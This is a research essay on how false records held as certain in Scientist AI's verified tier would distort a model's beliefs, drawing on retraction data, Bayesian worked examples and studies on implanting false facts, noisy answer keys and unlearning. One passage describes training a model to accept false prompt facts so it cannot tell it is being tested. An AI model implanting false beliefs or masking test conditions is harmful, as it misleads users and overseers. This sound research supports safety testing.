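By the time a journal retracts a paper, other researchers may have built on it. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reports that a journal recently withdrew an error-ridden cancer biology paper with nearly 200 citations. But a citation may be only a passing mention. The damage is easier to trace in medicine, where researchers regularly combine the numbers from several trials in a meta-analysis, usually as part of a systematic review of the evidence on a treatment.

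In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined how 1,330 retracted trials affected meta-analyses, as part of the VITALITY project. They searched the trials' 82,398 citations and found 847 systematic reviews that had included the trials' data in at least one meta-analysis. They then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses twice, first with all the original data to check that they got the published result, and then without the retracted trials.

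| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Whether the result was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| The direction of the effect, for example from benefit to harm | 8.4% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

Roughly four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their statistical significance when the retracted trials were removed. Removing sound trials would also change some results, because less data means more uncertainty, so the retracted trials may not have distorted every result in the table. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues cite an earlier study of 50 meta-analyses, which found that retractions had little influence. The damage depends partly on how much other evidence there is, and Xu and colleagues found that meta-analyses with few trials changed more often.

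Across 19 trials comparing droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for nausea after surgery, nausea was 36% more common with droperidol. The number of trials would have made this finding look unusually well supported, but journals later retracted 16 of them. When Xu and colleagues removed those 16, the remaining three showed no clear difference. One author can account for many retractions. Joachim Boldt, who is first on Oppenlaender's list of the most-retracted authors, has 129.

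Xu and colleagues also examined the guidelines doctors use to treat patients. They identified 68 reviews whose conclusions had changed substantially and 157 guideline documents that drew on those reviews. The guideline count probably overstates the number of bad recommendations, since a guideline may cite a review without using the distorted result. For instance, the guideline that cited the nausea review did not use the comparison between the two drugs.

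Half of the trials took more than 21 months to retract. But faster retraction would not have solved the whole problem, because 38% of the reviews came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. The figure was about a quarter in a smaller study of leading medical journals, summarised by CRESS, a French research centre. Many reviewers apparently did not check for retraction notices.

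### Publication and replication as entry tests

Publication in a journal is not enough to admit a finding to the verified tier as certain. Checking for retractions takes little effort and is worth doing, but it removes only the few errors that somebody has already found and acted on. According to slides from the US National Academies, reviewers should not rely on retraction status alone. The slides present a tool called INSPECT-SR, which has 21 checks for judging whether a trial is trustworthy, including 11 that examine the results themselves. Such checks could catch some invented data before a journal acts, though carefully invented data might still pass.

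Successful replication is a much better test, but it takes a lot of work. SCORE involved 865 researchers across all its studies, and teams completed replications for 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers. Predicting which findings would replicate might take less work. Groups of people predicted correctly about 76% to 78% of the time, while none of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective. Today's AI models may well do better than those methods, but a prediction is still weaker evidence than a new test.

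Replications also tend to find smaller effects than the original papers reported, as they did in 80% of the papers where Tyner and colleagues could compare effect sizes. A replication that finds a significant effect in the same direction is good evidence that the effect exists, but a poor reason to store the original number as exact. The replication standard that Bengio and colleagues suggest fits these fields poorly, because replication often confirms the direction of an effect but changes the estimate of its size.

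Even the claim that an effect exists can be replicated and still be false. As an invented example, suppose that half of 2,000 published findings are true, and that replication succeeds for 90% of the true ones and, by chance, for 2.5% of the false ones. Then 900 true findings and 25 false ones pass, so replication cuts the error rate from 50% to 2.7%. But if 100 of the false findings come from a flawed method that the replicators reuse, and 90% of those pass as well, the error rate is about 11%. A developer could lower the rate by requiring several replications with different methods. Even at 2.7%, though, a verified tier of 100,000 replicated findings would contain 2,700 false ones, each assigned a probability of 1.

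## What does one false certainty do to a model's other beliefs?

A false statement with a probability of 1 can make a model wrong about many other things. The model will treat sources that contradicted the statement as less reliable and theories that predicted something else as less probable. The mathematics below describes an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which follows the rules of probability without mistakes. A real network only approximates this ideal, but Scientist AI is trained to approach it.

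### Why a probability of 1 never comes down

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a statement A after a reasoner learns some evidence E:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

P(A) is the prior, P(E | A) is the probability of the evidence if A is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The top of the fraction is the probability that A and E are both true.

Suppose A is a record in the verified tier, and E is any evidence with P(E) > 0. The reasoner has conditioned on A, so P(A) = 1 and P(not A) = 0. The probability that A is false and E is true can't exceed P(not A), so it is also 0. Dividing it by P(E) gives P(not A | E) = 0, so A keeps its probability of 1 after the reasoner learns E.

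The difference between "nearly certain" and "certain" is easier to see in odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence E multiplies the odds of a statement A by P(E | A) / P(E | not A). Suppose a record gives a compound's melting point as 153 °C, and five laboratories independently get results that are each 20 times as likely if the record is false. The five results divide the odds by 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million. A reasoner who began 99.9% sure of the record ends up 0.03% sure. One who allowed a one-in-a-million chance of error drops to 24%, and one who began at 100% stays there. *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, notes that a probability of 1 corresponds to infinite log-odds, which no finite amount of ordinary evidence can produce.

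The statistician Dennis Lindley thought it unreasonable to ignore all possible evidence in this way. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) proposed "Cromwell's rule", which forbids giving any possibility a probability of zero or 1. The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be ..." (Understanding Uncertainty, *Cromwell's Law*). Lindley exempted logic, since a long and accurate calculation can settle the millionth digit of π. The rule therefore allows the verified tier to treat proofs as certain, but not measurements.

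Strictly, the rule concerns probabilities before the data arrive, and Lindley's own method treats the data as known. Treating data as known, like assuming that only true things are observed, is much safer for communication acts than for measurements.

Lindley also gives the best argument for ignoring small doubts. Let M be an assumption that is false with a small probability e, and let X be anything else you care about. Then

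P(X) = (1 − e) × P(X | M) + e × P(X | not M)

so P(X) and P(X | M) differ by at most e. (Lindley uses a looser limit of 2e.) If a record has a 99.9% chance of being right, treating it as certain changes any other probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. This is a small price for a much simpler calculation.

However, the guarantee holds only while e stays small. Lindley recommends using a simple assumption until the data suggest it might be false, and being prepared to abandon it then. A reasoner who has conditioned on the assumption can't do this, because the data no longer affect the assumption's probability.

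Small doubts about individual records also add up across a dataset. If each of a million records is independently 99.9% likely to be true, about 1,000 are expected to be false. The chance that every record is true is 0.999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or less than 1 in 10<sup>434</sup>. If M is "all the records are true", e is practically 1 and Lindley's limit offers no protection. Even with an error rate of one in a million, the chance that every record is true is only about 37%.

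If a false record directly contradicts a true one, as in the earlier example of the metal bar, the posterior is undefined because conditioning on both means dividing by zero. Other contradictions are harder to spot. "Bar A is longer than bar B", "bar B is longer than bar C" and "bar C is longer than bar A" are compatible in pairs but impossible together, so software that compared records two at a time would accept all three. A trained network would still output numbers, but there would be no correct posterior for them to approximate.

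Retraining doesn't necessarily remove the error. Bengio and colleagues describe adding new observations to the dataset while keeping all the old ones. To correct the error, someone has to find the false record, delete it and train the model again.

### How a good source loses its credit

Contextualization stores who made each claim, partly so that the model can weight sources by reliability. One way to judge a source is to compare its claims with those in the verified tier, but this works badly if the verified claims are wrong.

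Suppose a laboratory answers yes-or-no questions about materials. A reasoner starts with a 90% probability that the laboratory is reliable, meaning that it is right 95% of the time. Otherwise the laboratory is guessing and is right 50% of the time. In either case, its mistakes are independent of one another.

The verified tier contradicts the laboratory on three questions, and the tier is wrong on all three. Because the reasoner is certain of the tier, it counts three mistakes by the laboratory. After the first conflict, the calculation is:

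reliable and wrong: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045  
guessing and wrong: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05  
probability that the laboratory is reliable: 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.05) ≈ 0.47

A laboratory that guesses is ten times as likely to make a mistake as a reliable one (0.5 versus 0.05), so each conflict divides the odds of reliability by ten.

The loss of trust then affects the laboratory's next claim, on a new question where the tier has no record. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the claim is true equals the laboratory's chance of being right. Before the loss of trust, this is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

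| Conflicts with the tier | Odds that the laboratory is reliable | Probability that it is reliable | Probability that its next claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.09 to 1 | 8.3% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.009 to 1 | 0.9% | 50.4% |

After three false records, the reasoner learns almost nothing from a laboratory that was right every time. If those records in the tier had been correct, the laboratory would have passed three checks, and the reasoner's probability that it is reliable would have risen to 98.4%.

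This damage is reversible, unlike the false records. Each laboratory result that agrees with the tier multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so eleven agreements would more than restore the original trust. But those agreements may never occur if the tier's other records on the subject have the same fault.

The reasoner blames only the laboratory because the laboratory's claim is attributed to a source, while the measurement is recorded as fact. Attributing claims to sources is useful because, as Fornasiere and colleagues point out, we learn something about an engineering team's reasoning when its reported calculation conflicts with other evidence. When a measurement in the factual form conflicts with other evidence, the reasoner can't conclude that the measurement is wrong.

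### From one source to other beliefs

Sources that share the tier's errors gain credibility. Suppose a website starts with a 10% chance of being reliable, by the same definition, and gives the same three wrong answers as the tier. Its chance of being reliable rises to about 43%. If the website and the laboratory then disagree on a new question, and their errors are independent, the reasoner will give the website's answer a probability of about 69%. Before the three false records, it would have strongly favoured the laboratory.

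The reasoner may also adopt a false explanation to reconcile the data. Say the compound really melts at 135 °C, three laboratories have published that value, and somebody swapped two digits when entering 153 in the verified tier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three explanations would account for the mismatch equally well:

| Explanation | Prior probability | Posterior if the record can be wrong | Posterior if it can't |
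|---|---|---|---|
| A typing error in the record | 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 0% |
| The compound has two crystal forms with different melting points | 2 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 67% |
| All three laboratories used impure samples | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 33% |

Treating the record as certain rules out the typing error, so the probability of that error shifts to the remaining explanations. The reasoner now thinks the compound probably has a second crystal form, which nobody has reported. Crystal forms of a drug can dissolve at different speeds, so the reasoner may also start to doubt how well the tablets work, even though the original record wasn't about tablets.

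Logical deduction spreads the error with no loss of confidence. In the earlier example of a chemical, the dataset gave the lethal dose as anything above 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, when the real figure was 5. A 70-kilogram adult who swallows 7 grams takes 100 milligrams per kilogram. The reasoner deduces that this dose is not lethal, although it is twenty times the real threshold. Because the record has a probability of 1 and the conclusion follows from it, the conclusion also has a probability of 1. The same record makes the reasoner falsely certain that every dose between 5 and 500 milligrams per kilogram is not lethal.

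A false record can also eliminate a true theory. If the theory makes the record impossible, its posterior probability falls to zero, and no later success can raise it. Bengio and colleagues require the prior to include at least one correct causal model, meaning a correct account of what causes what. Such a model can keep a nonzero probability after a false record if it gave the record even a small probability. But the reasoner still rules out the actual world, because the false record is true in every world it considers possible.

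### When do errors stay local?

Many false certainties do little harm. If y is independent of x, then P(y | x) = P(y), so a mistake about x does not change the model's belief about y. A wrong rainfall total for one village on one day in 1931 has few logical links to anything else. Even a climate average that includes it will barely change if it draws on thousands of other readings.

Independent errors also do fairly little damage to the reasoner's trust in sources. In the laboratory example, if the laboratory and the tier agree on 19 of 20 shared questions and clash on one, the odds that the laboratory is reliable become 9 × 1.9<sup>19</sup> × 0.1, or about 178,000 to 1. The reasoner expects even a reliable laboratory to make an occasional mistake, so one clash hardly matters.

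With one false record per thousand, scattered at random, the chance that three or more of those 20 records are false is about 1 in 900,000. Even if three were false, a laboratory that was right every time would agree with the other 17. Those agreements would outweigh the three disagreements, and the probability that the laboratory is reliable would be 99.8%.

Now suppose the same thousand false records all come from one miscalibrated instrument. The error rate is still one in a thousand, but all 20 records that overlap with the laboratory's work may be false. The laboratory would then contradict the tier whenever it was right, as would every other accurate source on the subject. A source that calibrated its instrument against the faulty one would look very accurate. A developer who knew only the overall error rate could not tell these two datasets apart.

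Bengio and colleagues argue that factual statements constrain one another, so that "fixing one propagates consistency pressure across the entire dataset". They consider this a strength, and it should help a model notice when a popular claim doesn't fit the evidence. But the pressure is just as strong when the fixed statement is false.

### Learning what the curators would certify

A false record can also affect how a network learns what the factual form means. If people select the records for the verified tier, a network trained on those records could learn to recognise either true statements or statements that these people would certify. Correct records fit both rules equally well, so they can't distinguish between them.

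False records favour the second rule. Imagine a million records with 1,000 errors, and a network that has learned the first rule well enough to give each false record a probability of only 1%. Its penalty is about 4.6 per false record, or 4,600 in total. A network that has learned the curators' habits, including their mistakes, could avoid nearly all of it. A prior favouring short descriptions would count against the second rule if that rule took longer to state. But reducing the penalty by 4,600 would offset about 6,600 extra bits of description, roughly the information in 830 characters of plain text. That is enough to describe several bad habits, such as trusting a particular database or never correcting for air pressure.

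Bengio says in the interview with 80,000 Hours that developers have no labels for what an AI should believe, so a model trained on what people say learns to answer as people would. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows when that differs from what people would say. The verified tier is meant to help by providing labels for truth, but people decide which statements get those labels.

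The standard may be close to popular agreement at first. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that an early version could use language models and some human oversight to collect verified facts, keeping only those that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio replied, "that's exactly the plan." He was discussing a rough first system to which the mathematical guarantees probably would not apply. The filter would exclude most disputed claims. But near-universal agreement is still a fact about what people believe, and requiring it would also exclude most specialised measurements, because the public has no opinion on them.

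In his November 2025 talk, Bengio argued that a model's confident answers can be trusted because its training labels are certain. He imagined using the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every statement in the training data has a label that is certainly correct.
2. With enough data and computing power, the classifier learns to give correct labels to new statements that it can deduce from what it was given.
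3. At worst, it learns a narrower rule, and calls true only what humans would say can be deduced.
4. Its confident answers can therefore be trusted, although it may answer "unknown" when it actually knows.

Bengio accepts the worst case in step 3 because a model that withholds some knowledge can still be safe. The guardrail can treat "unknown" as a reason to refuse.

If some labels are false, step 1 fails, and the worst case in step 3 is no longer safe. The statements humans would certify are a subset of the true ones only if humans never certify anything false. Otherwise, a classifier that learns the human rule perfectly can confidently repeat human errors, including on new statements that resemble the false records, and more training would make it better at repeating them.

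The formal version of the argument has the same gap. At one setting of Bengio and colleagues' definition of "epistemic caution", the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become rare with enough training, assuming that the Predictor converges to the posterior. For a false record the posterior is 100%, so a Predictor that gives it 99.9% passes the test, and one that gives it 1% fails for being overconfident. They compare the remaining overconfidence to overconfidence in well-established theories that new experiments later overturn, and expect it to become rarer as training continues, but further training should make the Predictor more confident in a false record.

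The reasoner also can't detect the problem by examining its own confidence. Lindley cites a proof by the statistician Philip Dawid that every Bayesian is certain of being well calibrated. In Lindley's example, someone is sure that a sequence of zeros and ones comes from fair coin tosses. After 100 zeros in a row, this person still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one and considers the run a very unlikely accident.

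### Can the correct records outweigh a false one?

One could reply that a large dataset should protect the model, because a false statement will fit badly with thousands of true ones. Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument against private meanings for latent statements. They argue that a meaning that fits the evidence badly makes the network's description of the data longer, and that training favours short descriptions.

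The argument is convincing for statements that the model can treat as possibly false. Less likely explanations take longer to describe: one with a prior probability of p takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits. In the melting-point example, the typing error takes about 10 bits, the second crystal form about 19 and the impure samples about 20. If "the compound melts at 153 °C" were only somebody's claim, the model would choose the shortest explanation, the typing error, and conclude that the claim was wrong.

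If the claim is recorded as certain, the model can no longer reject it as false. The three laboratories' results still make the record hard to explain, so the model has to accept a less likely explanation for it. Adding more correct records makes this one harder to explain, but never allows the model to reject it.

Developers can still limit the damage from a false record by restricting it to one sample on one afternoon. The most probable remaining explanation may then be a strange accident with that sample, which has few consequences for anything else. "Compound C melts at 153 °C" is harder to contain because it applies to every sample. Developers could also calculate how probable each record is given the others before the model conditions on it. A record with swapped digits would probably stand out, and a person could check it.

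Neither protection works well against a faulty instrument. Its false records agree with one another, so each one looks normal beside the rest. Explaining a thousand of them as separate accidents, at 20 bits each, would take 20,000 bits, while a false law of nature that accounted for all of them might take only a few hundred. Because the model prefers short descriptions, it would then adopt the false law.

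## Do language models spread and keep errors from sources they trust?

The evidence is indirect, because no published experiment appears to have planted false records in a verified tier, trained a language model on it and measured how far the errors spread. Researchers have taught models which labels to trust, implanted false facts in them and rewarded them for wrong answers, but none of these experiments used Scientist AI's training method. The results suggest that a network can absorb an error from a trusted source and reason from it, that scattered errors do less harm than consistent ones, and that errors are hard to remove once learned.

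### Learning which label to trust

A model can learn from its training data that one label goes with true statements and another with false ones. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about 4,000 famous people, with most of the names replaced by random aliases. Some training examples were definitions, such as one linking the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra, and others were questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for definitions that matched the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

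The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, this time without questions and answers, so only the tags hinted at which definitions to rely on. When they later asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on the definitions with the first tag. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and was stronger in larger models. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, however, the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen, than on those with the first tag, and this result remains unexplained.

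Another version of the experiment used imperfect tags, so it most closely resembles a verified tier that contains errors. Definitions with the trusted tag were correct 95% of the time, and definitions with the distrusted tag were wrong 95% of the time. The model absorbed the wrong definitions with the trusted tag more than the correct definitions with the distrusted tag, even though the questions and answers in the same training data supported the correct ones. When the tags were right only half the time, the model disregarded them and favoured the definitions that matched the answers. The few errors in a verified tier that is nearly always right could therefore be more harmful, because the label outweighs the evidence against them.

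The model may also not retain the source of what it learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to detect which tag had come with an alias. The classifier did no better than guessing when the tag came first in the definition, as in the main experiment, but it succeeded when the alias came first. If a model stores claims without their source, it can't easily stop relying on them when that source turns out to be bad.

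### How far an implanted fact reaches

A false fact can affect a model's answers on subjects that seem only distantly related to it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. For each false fact, another AI model wrote 40,000 documents as if the fact were true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning.

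They then gave the model tasks that didn't mention the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven, suggesting safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. The model generally worked from the false temperature. After learning that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it is actually the square), it gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The false facts also carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

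Asking the model to think again hardly helped. When the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, it relied on the implanted facts only slightly less. In a test of six facts in a different model, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. In one reasoning trace, the model noted that 350 °F is the common advice but still settled on 450 °F.

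The method worked less well for false claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Plausible falsehoods held up much better. This is a problem for measurements because most measurement errors are plausible. For example, a melting point of 153 °C looks no stranger than one of 135 °C.

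However, implanting a false belief typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but the false fact affected its answers on other subjects much more when the documents were varied. One false record in a verified tier is a single sentence, so a model might never learn it from ordinary training, or might learn to repeat it without drawing any conclusions from it. A faulty instrument is a bigger worry, because it can produce thousands of records that textbooks and reviews then build on. Scientist AI might also need less text than Llama did, since it is trained to find explanations that connect statements, but this is untested.

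### When warnings don't work

Slocum and colleagues also varied how trustworthy the documents looked. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody made no clear difference to how well the model learned them. They then added warnings at the top of the documents, stating that the document was false, that it was a fake from "Makebelievistan", or which parts were untrue. The warnings helped only with the most absurd claims. Telling the model to pretend that the content was true stopped it from learning the false claim, but only when the training text was a conversation.

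These results cast doubt on the idea of communication acts, which relies on a model learning that somebody made a claim without also learning that the claim is true. Llama seems to have learned the claim even when the text said it was false. The model in the experiment with tags did learn to use its labels, probably because its training rewarded this and Llama's didn't. The tags helped that model predict the answers to questions, whereas Llama could predict its documents just as well without using the warnings. Scientist AI's verified records and compulsory latent variables are supposed to reward the model during training for separating what was claimed from what is true. If they do, Scientist AI should cope better than Llama, though only an experiment could confirm this.

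More recently, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead tried to train a model to treat any statement inside a "facts" tag in its prompt as knowledge it already has. This is useful for safety tests, since a model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. They generated about 10,000 false facts and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on hundreds of documents for each one, with the fact itself in the tag. They also included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

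The behavior also appeared with facts that were not in the training data. On simple questions, the original model accepted an unseen false fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model also made up supporting authorities, and in one case it dismissed the true account as outdated.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of hidden doubt using a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into the words it most resembles. When the original model processed a false fact in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. The test only counts certain words, so it could miss other forms of doubt. Still, training on the label might have removed signals that a developer hoped to use to find false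 records.

The comparison with a verified tier is loose, because these facts were in the prompt and not in the training data. The belief was also fairly shallow, since the model gave up the false fact after a user pushed back twice more often than models that had learned it from thousands of documents.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Developers already train models on reference answers that nobody questions during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually applied to mathematics and programming, a model tries a problem several times. A program compares each attempt with an answer key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the key is wrong, the program rewards the wrong answer.

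Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that much of a supposedly wrong answer key was right, which explains why some earlier studies found that models learned almost as well from it as from a correct one. When they checked 20 answers that one of these studies had labelled incorrect, 8 were correct. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. They removed about 16% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

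A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this cleaned-up wrong key scored 8.5% to 10% lower on mathematics tests than with a correct key. It did about as well when the program rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box. When only 10% of the key was wrong, the model scored 1.5% lower. Methods designed to compensate for wrong answers hardly helped. The wrong answers in this key were the model's own earlier mistakes, so training rewarded errors it already tended to make.

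Human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

Other results are more encouraging. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, corrupted up to 90% of the training answers. Models that had already seen a lot of relevant material, such as Qwen models on mathematics and science, kept improving despite the wrong answers. Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph puzzles performed worse once at least half the answers were wrong. Llama matched the answer key almost equally well whether the key was right or wrong, which suggests it was memorising the wrong answers.

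*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a theory of when a model can learn from an unreliable checker. It depends on

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7, the difference between the two rates. As long as J is above zero, the checker's errors mostly slow learning. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero wrong answers come to dominate. In experiments on programming tasks, the change occurred at zero, as predicted.

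This is reassuring if the checker's errors are random, but an error in the answer key affects the same question every time. If the key gives 153 °C for a compound that melts at 135 °C, the checker rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts a wrong one. J is then negative for that question, even if it is close to 1 for the whole key. The model can improve overall and still learn the wrong melting point.

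### Scattered and consistent errors

How well errors average out depends on whether the model can predict them. In Krestnikov's experiments with small models, the correct solution kept an advantage even when random mistakes outnumbered it. With four random wrong solutions for each correct one, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability, but the trained model gave it 36%.

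Consistent errors had the opposite effect. When 60% of the training solutions followed a single false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. That rose to 90% when 80% of the training solutions followed the rule. The pattern also appeared in ordinary text. Krestnikov made consistent swaps in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, such as replacing every "France" with "Japan", and the models showed no preference for the original version.

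Errors that vary in a predictable way can also cause trouble. In another test, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the size of the mistake depended on a single digit in the problem, so a model could learn when to expect which mistake. The correct solution's share was about 44%, compared with about 55% when the mistakes were random. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular wrong one in the training data. A sensor that reads too high only on hot days would make this kind of predictable error.

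### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Models are also slow to reflect that a source has been withdrawn. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open models on 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, early enough for the news to be in the models' training data. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether the paper had been retracted.

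| Model | Retracted papers it recognised | Share it called not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 | 88% |

All three models missed the same 125 papers. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, the reasons it gave were often wrong. Gemma's output listed data fabrication among the reasons a journal had withdrawn a paper on superconductivity, but that reason was not in the official notice.

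The models wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times among 34,070 unretracted papers when given the title and abstract, and 55 times when given the full text. So they were not guessing and had some knowledge of retractions, but they seldom used it. Their explanations for wrong answers often stated that the text did not mention a retraction, as if they had only searched the text for a notice.

The models in this test were offline, and Thelwall notes that versions with web access can look up a paper's status. The test also measured whether models could identify the papers' status, not whether they repeated the findings. A model might describe a claim about superconductivity as discredited without connecting this to a particular abstract. It might also present a retracted finding as true because its training data includes many papers that cite it.

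The models also could not make up for this by spotting bad papers themselves. When Thelwall asked whether the published papers contained clear errors in their methods, the models answered yes for most. Gemma answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal.

### Can a model forget a claim?

If a model has learned a claim from a retracted paper, developers might try to remove the claim without training a new model, which is called unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, August 2026) tested several unlearning methods on claims from computer science, medicine and retracted papers. The retracted set had 141 claims from 91 papers in Dolma, a public collection of text used to train the open model OLMo.

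The researchers wrote up to eight questions about each claim, including true-or-false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank. They divided these into two sets that covered the same claims in different ways. They then trained a model to stop giving the right answers to the first set, and used the second to check whether this had removed the claim or only those particular answers. They also tested what the model retained about related papers and how it scored on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

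The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the retracted papers. "Gradient difference" trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely while keeping other answers likely. "Preference method" treats the unwanted answers as ones people dislike, and also trains the model to protect other knowledge.

| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Claims from related papers | MMLU |
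|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before | 88 | 85 | 87 | 59 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 45 | 78 | 86 | 59 |
| OLMo, preference method | 63 | 75 | 69 | 55 |
| Llama, before | 85 | 76 | 84 | 65 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 68 | 75 | 85 | 65 |
| Llama, preference method | 33 | 13 | 66 | 51 |

Gradient difference did little harm to other knowledge, but most of the forgetting was superficial. OLMo's score on the questions used for unlearning fell by almost half, while its score on other questions about the same claims fell by only 7 points. The results depend somewhat on which questions are used for unlearning. When the researchers used the second set instead, OLMo's score on the first fell from 88% to 55%.

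The preference method had a much stronger effect on Llama, which then got only 13% of the other questions right. But Llama also lost 14 points on MMLU and 18 points on claims from related papers. The low score may not show forgetting, because a model that knew nothing could score above 13% by guessing on the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Llama may have learned to avoid the right answers, or to answer in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

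A careful developer would want a model to retain the information that the paper made the claim and that the journal withdrew the paper, but to stop using the paper as evidence. Forgetting also falls short of this goal, because a model that has lost the claim entirely can't flag it for anyone.

### Four ways to correct a model

Unlearning is one of at least four ways to correct a trained model, and none of these studies compares them all directly.

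| Correction | What developers change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the record | The training data and the whole model | Cost, and other records that repeat the error |
| Editing or unlearning | Parts of the trained model | Shallow changes or damage to other knowledge |
| Training on a correction | The trained model, using new text | The amount of text, and side effects |
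| Looking up the current status | Only what the model sees when it answers | The model has to find the notice and act on it |

Of the four options, only retraining is certain to remove the record's direct influence. It can't remove the indirect influence of papers that relied on the same result unless developers find those papers too. Because each correction requires a new training run, developers would probably save up corrections and leave known errors in the model until the next run.

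Editing is meant to change the few internal numbers that store a particular fact. Slocum and colleagues tested a leading method, AlphaEdit, and found that it often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, so the model didn't use the new fact consistently. Making many differently worded edits did not solve the problem. They inserted false facts, but there is no obvious reason a correction would be easier to insert.

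Training on a correction looks more promising for an ordinary language model. In the same study, training on synthetic documents gave the model a new, false belief and, for most facts, also made its internal activity represent the old, true belief as false. Developers could use the same method to replace a false belief with a true one, for about $80 of generated text per fact. But Slocum and colleagues found that the model sometimes brought up the new fact where it wasn't relevant, and Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single implanted fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

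Looking up a paper's current status is the fastest option, since a retraction can take effect as soon as the journal announces it. There is a little evidence that models can detect a clear notice. Three of the papers in Thelwall's large comparison set were retracted and had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the models identified the papers as retracted in eight of nine attempts.

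Subtler warnings may not work as well. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with an answer from a source, and stated how reliable the source was. With four options, a model should ignore a source that is right 25% of the time and rule out the answer of a source that is never right. Both models shifted towards the source's answer in both cases. A model that looks up a paper and reads that the paper is unreliable might still lean towards its conclusion.

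Developers could train a model to accept whatever a status database adds to its prompt, much as Sutradhar and Roger did with their "facts" tag. Corrections would then be more effective, but the model would accept the database's mistakes just as readily.

How well Scientist AI can correct a record depends on whether the record is a communication act or a fact. Bengio and colleagues describe adding records to the old dataset for later training runs, but they don't mention withdrawing any. This works well for communication acts. If a journal publishes a paper in 2026 and retracts it in 2028, both events happened, and a model that knows about both can lower its confidence in the finding.

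A false measurement recorded as fact would still be treated as certain even if developers stored a retraction notice beside it. They would have to delete the record before the next training run, along with any records in the verified tier that were derived from it.

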